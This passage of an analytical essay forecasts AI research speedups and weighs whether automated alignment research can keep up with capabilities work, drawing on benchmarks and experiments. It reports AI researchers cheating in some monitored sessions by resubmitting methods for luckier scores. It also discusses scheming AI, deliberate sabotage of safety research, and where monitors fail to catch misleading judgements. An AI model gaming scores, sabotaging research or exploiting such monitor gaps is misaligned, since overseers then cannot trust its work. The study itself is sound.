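| Each ECI point adds more and more to the software speedup | July or December 2027 | METR's estimate, and a guess about the speedup a year ago |
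| Davidson's toy model, assuming that software progress explodes | 2027 | The present speedup |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

Several of these methods ignore the extra speed that further automation would bring, which makes them conservative in that respect. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. A mistake about how much AI is speeding up that company would shift several of the dates in the same direction.

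The earliest date, February 2027, is the most fragile because it rests on simulated futures that had a probability of less than 4% in the model, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Relying on them is reasonable if METR's figure is right, but METR wouldn't be surprised by a much lower one.

How far METR's result should move someone's estimate depends heavily on how much they trusted the old model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a speedup this high 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from the model's 4%, the probability that the speedup is real rises only to 20%. Someone who trusted the model less and started at 30% would now be at 72%.

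According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but the documentation for Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR published. Mowshowitz found METR's result unsurprising and thought that forecasters who were shocked by it had been too slow to believe what the companies were telling them. When Lifland and colleagues also require a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the model's predicted date moves later, because the futures that meet both requirements have slower growth than those that match only the November figure.

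If Tadepalli is right that extra chips caused over half of the acceleration, further gains in AI ability will speed up research less than the forecasts assume. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the chips used to run experiments, so both could be right.

METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) says it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work, though he notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A SAR must also be good at messy work, and Epoch's test suggests that current AI isn't.

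Jaffe and Sherburn likewise warn that AI has so far improved on their tasks by tuning and adapting known methods, and that its progress may slow once further gains require new ideas. This objection is stronger against forecasts of runaway progress than against forecasts of a SAR in 2027. The experts in TasteVal didn't invent new methods either, and an AI that tunes and adapts known methods better than the best researchers could take over much of their work before it produces any original ideas.

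Whether AI can then keep speeding up its own improvement also depends on how much of the work people still do. Jaffe and Sherburn added their recent trend to the model of this process in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, software progress sustains itself over most of the plausible range for how much an improvement in researchers speeds up research. If a third of the research budget still pays for human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

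## How alignment speedups change with the human benchmark

All of these forecasts concern research that makes AI more capable. To judge whether alignment research can keep up, a planner also needs to estimate how much AI would speed it up, and the easiest way is to use the capabilities figures. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's step-by-step estimate, an AI workforce speeds up research about 4 times if it is as good as the company's median researcher, 10 times if it matches the present mix of researchers, and 26 times if it matches the best one. If alignment research sped up by the same factors, ten years of alignment work at human pace would take about 29, 12 or 5 months.

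Borrowing these figures for alignment research makes sense only if it needs much the same skills as capabilities research, its best researchers are ahead of the median by a similar factor, its experiments need about as much compute, and its results are about as easy to check. Alignment research probably needs less compute, which would make the borrowed figures too low on that count, but its results are harder to check, which has the opposite effect.

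### Where the skills overlap

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to check whether a number has gone up, such as a score for how well an AI predicts text. In what he calls normal science, they have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can correct their mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue about the work.

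Capabilities research is partly about improving metrics and partly normal science. A lot of alignment research is normal science too. One of Carlsmith's examples is a study which found that training language models on insecure code made them misaligned more generally. Someone who can design a good capabilities experiment can probably design one like that.

But alignment researchers also have to work out how future AI might go wrong, and decide whether a large body of evidence shows that a system is safe. This is conceptual work, and an AI could be excellent at capabilities experiments without being good at it.

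### AI as a judge of safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can tell which of two safety research proposals is better. Their benchmark is unrelated to TasteVal, in which AI designs capabilities experiments. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted such proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four raters, who scored it alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

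Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't raise this overall, but when a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion, colleagues who hadn't taken part in it agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues reviewed the recordings to see why people had disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

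For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and they limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal as the label 77% of the time. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs in which someone else had scored both proposals.

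Fable 5 scored highest among the AI systems, with 60% at maximum effort and 48% at low effort. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none of them was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score could easily be off by ten percentage points. The scores are from August 2026, so they don't include newer systems such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Opus 5 was near chance here, although it was about as good as the experts on TasteVal. This is the best available sign that good taste in capabilities research doesn't guarantee good taste in alignment research. It isn't conclusive, because in TasteVal an AI can run experiments and learn from them, whereas here it has to judge a proposal on paper. Opus 5 might be just as bad at judging capabilities proposals on paper.

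Fable 5's score probably understates its judgement a little. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, far worse than chance. Baig and colleagues found that AI systems give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The comparison also slightly favours the researchers because they, unlike the AI, had discussed the proposals with a colleague.

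However, the benchmark contains only the clearest cases. Experienced researchers barely agreed with each other on ordinary pairs of proposals.

These percentages don't convert into the taste scale of the AI Futures Model. Suppose the better proposal in each pair is worth three times as much as the worse one. Someone who chooses correctly 77% of the time gets only 15% more value than someone who does so 60% of the time. The difference would be larger if they were choosing one proposal from a hundred. Nobody knows how much more valuable a good safety project is than a worse one.

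### Agreeing with experts and being right

The labels record some researchers' preferences, which could be wrong. One researcher provided 38 of the 92 labels, so an AI's score depends a good deal on whether it agrees with that person. An AI could also learn what the researchers like without getting better at judging research. When Baig and colleagues showed AI systems examples of past preferences, the systems often relied on crude rules based on, for example, which techniques a particular researcher favoured.

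Baig and colleagues reply that there is no better standard. Nobody can yet check a forecast of what future AI will do, so a test of the hardest-to-verify work has to rely on human judgement. They therefore looked for cases where researchers agree. They also point out that an AI that predicts experts' judgements well would be useful because it could give feedback in the experts' place.

This is a good defence of the benchmark as a test of whether AI can replace an experienced researcher's opinion. But a planner can't use it to find out whether AI has reached the level of a superhuman AI researcher in alignment, because an AI that noticed a flaw all ten researchers had missed would lose a point.

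*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests getting around the problem by giving AI the notes and code from projects that people finished after the AI's training data ends, and seeing how well it continues them. The outcomes of these projects are already known, but the method only covers questions that people managed to settle.

### Ten years of research with a smaller need for compute

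The borrowed multipliers include a penalty for scarce compute. To suit capabilities research, Kokotajlo and Lifland made this penalty harsher than the six AI safety researchers they asked had suggested. For alignment research, it seems better to use the safety researchers' median answer, which was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the compute.

Two more polls support this. When Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how much faster people would work with ten times their present compute, the median safety researcher said 1.18 times. In a Twitter poll with 185 answers, the median was towards the high end of the range from 1.2 to 2 times. Carlsmith also thinks alignment experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. But he says that if ordinary training turned out to produce AI that secretly schemes against people, researchers might have to test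 many ways of training large models from scratch.

If the rate of loss stays the same, a thirtieth of the compute gives 47% of the speed. Staff who work 30 times as fast then make research 14 times as fast, rather than 7 times, so all three multipliers double.

| AI workforce is as good as | Capabilities multiplier | Ten years take | Multiplier with the safety researchers' answer | Ten years take |
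|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median researcher | 4 | 29 months | 8 | 14 months |
| The present mix | 10 | 12 months | 21 | 6 months |
| The best researcher | 26 | 5 months | 52 | 2 months |

The other factors are the same as before, and none of them comes from evidence about alignment teams.

The new input is no better, because it comes from an informal Slack poll of the six safety researchers, whose answers ranged from 20% to 100%. The lowest answer gives a multiplier of 1.7 for median AI, which would shorten ten years of research to six, while the highest gives 113 for the best AI, which would shorten it to one month. The calculation also assumes that alignment researchers keep the chips they have now. It is good evidence that the compute penalty matters, but not that ten years of research would take 14 months.

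### Would median researchers be enough?

The quality factor matters most if alignment depends on a few exceptional people. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about whether it does.

OpenAI's 2023 plan assumed that alignment speedups mostly don't change with the human benchmark. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who was leading the effort with Ilya Sutskever, described a plan to train an automated "roughly human-level alignment researcher" and then have it work out how to align superintelligence. He didn't specify which human he meant by "roughly human-level". The company committed 20% of the compute it had secured so far, and the target date was mid-2027. Leike especially wanted to hire machine-learning researchers and engineers who had done little alignment work, because he thought they could make a big difference. That makes sense if much of the work needs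 general skill more than special insight into alignment.

Leike later moved to Anthropic, where he and his colleagues tested a version of the idea. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that human researchers should hand well-specified problems to AI and work on the vaguer, riskier ones themselves. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a well-specified problem in which a weak AI model has to train a stronger one. This resembles the future problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

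Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI reached 0.97 in five days, with its copies working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Its best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on code (0.47). However, one of the top methods made no significant difference when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's training system.

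Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same experiment, suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. That seems right for this problem, because the models were small, a training run took less than two hours and a computer scored every attempt. A company couldn't try as many ideas if each experiment used a large share of its chips.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On average, the AI's methods overtook the best human proposals after six hours. Starting the AI from a researcher's idea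 didn't improve its results, so it apparently didn't need guidance from experienced people on these problems.

The researchers had only one attempt and never saw how their method scored, while the AI could try more than 150 methods for a single fault. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result more as a reason to divide the work than as a contest. People would choose the tests and refine the methods that AI finds.

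The AI's measured advantage also depends on which human it is compared with. Anthropic reports that the AI closed an average of 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect score, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. The AI did about four times as well as the average proposal but only 20% better than the best one. This implies that the best proposal closed around 70% of the gap and the other five averaged about 10%.

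This is rare evidence about the gap between the best alignment researchers and the rest, and the sevenfold difference is close to the 6.25 from the survey of capabilities researchers. But it covers only one problem, and the best of six single attempts depends heavily on luck. The scoring also exaggerates differences, because a method gets no credit unless it improves every test.

These experiments provide good evidence that AI doesn't need exceptional taste to do alignment research when a computer can score the results, but little evidence about problems where a computer can't. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike argues only that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as adding that people still have to do the work.

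### The case for rare insight

According to Carlsmith, some people think that conceptual research is basically the only alignment research that matters. On this view, more experiments based on a mistaken picture of the problem won't correct the picture. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from physics. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A thousand more physicists of median ability might have spent the years in between refining theories of the aether.

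Physics recovered because experiments eventually exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't count on this. If researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe, they may discover the error only after the company has deployed it, so someone has to judge its safety correctly the first time.

A staff of the best researchers might be only twice as fast as a staff of median ones if most alignment work is ordinary, but 20 or more times as fast if it depends on rare insight. The table keeps the multiplier of 21 for AI that matches the present mix of researchers, and the earlier assumption that this mix is halfway between the two staffs on a logarithmic scale.

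| Speed of an all-best staff, all-median staff = 1 | Ten years with median AI | Ten years with the best AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6.25 | 14 months | 2 months |
| 20 | 26 months | 1 month |

If the ratio is 2, a planner hardly needs to know which human the AI resembles. If it is 20, and the planner mistakes AI that matches the median researcher for AI that matches the best, work expected to take a month will take more than two years. The problem is worse under the stronger version of the insight view, because a staff without anyone capable of the crucial idea might never have it, however long they work, and no multiplier can represent that possibility.

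Nobody has measured this ratio for conceptual alignment research, and doing so would probably be difficult. TASTE reports that researchers with years of experience agree on which proposal is better only 53% of the time, so they may not agree on who the best researcher is either. Discussing AI as good as the top human experts, Carlsmith similarly asks who is to say which experts those are.

### Carlsmith's middle way

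Carlsmith expects that building safe superintelligence will take a good deal of conceptual research. But he doubts that people need major conceptual advances to build AI that does alignment research as well as the top human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that normal science will mostly be enough for that. AI could take over experimental work first, because people are fairly good at evaluating it, and then run a huge number of experiments to find ways of evaluating conceptual work.

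For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help, using different methods to check what it tells them. If a method lets them get the right answer in a subject they can't judge themselves, it might also help people check an AI's conceptual research on alignment. Similarly, Anthropic hopes its experiment on weak teachers will lead to a general way for a weak supervisor to train a stronger AI, which could then be used to train AI for vaguer tasks.

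Suppose eight of the ten years are experimental work and two are conceptual, and that AI can't speed up the conceptual work. At the speedups above, median AI finishes the experimental work in about 12 months, so the whole programme takes three years. Replacing median AI with the best AI saves only 10 months, because the two conceptual years remain. If median AI could also speed up the conceptual work by the same factor, the company would save 21 months.

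On these assumptions, finding a way to trust ordinary AI with conceptual work helps about twice as much as getting brilliant AI for the experiments. This conclusion depends on the invented split, but it holds as long as conceptual work makes up more than about a tenth of the total. Carlsmith's proposal is therefore attractive even to someone who doubts that median AI has much insight. He acknowledges that it could still fail if good evaluation methods arrive too late or if the AI deliberately sabotages the research.

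### When nobody can check the result

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, even about an AI that is not deceptive. They worry mainly about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training an AI on human approval teaches it to produce work that people approve of, so on these tasks the remaining mistakes will be the ones that reviewers are worst at noticing. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

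They think alignment research has more of these tasks than capabilities research has. A capabilities researcher can train a model and measure whether it improved. An alignment researcher wants to know how an AI would behave in situations where it could do serious harm, but can't safely put it in those situations. The researcher has to test something else and judge how much the result means.

Combining many results is just as hard. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI isn't scheming, but that all rest on the same assumption about how AI works. As an invented example, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence, even if they contain no other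 mistakes. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or fifty times as high.

Running more copies of an AI, or running them faster, doesn't solve this. It may make the problem worse, because copies of one AI tend to share assumptions and because reviewers with a thousand papers to read will check each one less carefully. Producing ten years' worth of papers in 14 months is therefore not the same as making ten years of progress. A failed training run soon exposes most bad capabilities papers, but a company might not find out which alignment papers were bad until it had relied on them.

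Some evidence suggests that cheating is manageable for now. Chen and colleagues used another AI to monitor 1,601 work sessions by their AI researchers, and it found cheating in 2.4% of them. Some of the AI researchers resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. But those tasks had automatic scoring and written rules. This kind of monitor wouldn't catch a misleading judgement about what an experiment means, because such a judgement breaks no rule.

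### Alignment compared with capabilities

A planner mostly needs to know how fast alignment research is compared with capabilities research, not how fast it is in itself. Suppose the company needs A years of alignment research, at human pace, before its AI reaches a dangerous level that is C years of capabilities research away. AI speeds up alignment research by a factor of a and capabilities research by a factor of c. Alignment is ready in time if

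A / a < C / c

Doubling a and c brings both dates forward but doesn't change which comes first. The table shows how much alignment research the company has done by the time capabilities research has advanced ten years, using multipliers from the earlier calculations.

| Capabilities multiplier | Alignment multiplier | Years of alignment research done |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 26 | 52 | 20 |
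| 26 | 26 | 10 |
| 26 | 8 | 3 |

The top two rows have the same outcome, even though work happens six times as fast in one as in the other. Speed still matters for anything that AI doesn't accelerate, such as passing laws. In the bottom row, AI matches the best researchers at capabilities work but only the median at alignment work, so the company gets three years of alignment research when it may have been counting on 20.

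Such a gap can open even if AI doesn't replace the whole staff. Suppose a company's AI has taste in capabilities experiments two standard deviations above the median researcher's, but only median taste in alignment. Under the AI Futures Model's plain average, the team's taste rises 2.1-fold in capabilities research and 1.1-fold in alignment research. All else equal, ten years of capabilities progress would then come with only about five years of alignment progress.

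The gap is smaller if a few leaders already set the direction for everyone else. If the human staff's effective taste is assumed to be 1.92, the AI improves capabilities research 1.2-fold and alignment research hardly at all. Alignment research's smaller need for compute could also offset the gap. In the calculation for ten years of research, it gave alignment a twofold advantage, about the same size as the gap in taste under the plain average.

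But assuming median taste in alignment may be generous, given that most AI systems did no better than chance on TASTE. The gap could also grow, because a company can train AI on capabilities experiments by rewarding measurable improvements but has no equally reliable reward for good judgement about safety. If its evaluators test only capabilities experiments, they could truthfully tell the planner that the AI has better research taste than 98% of the staff, and the planner would have no reason to suspect that alignment research was falling behind.
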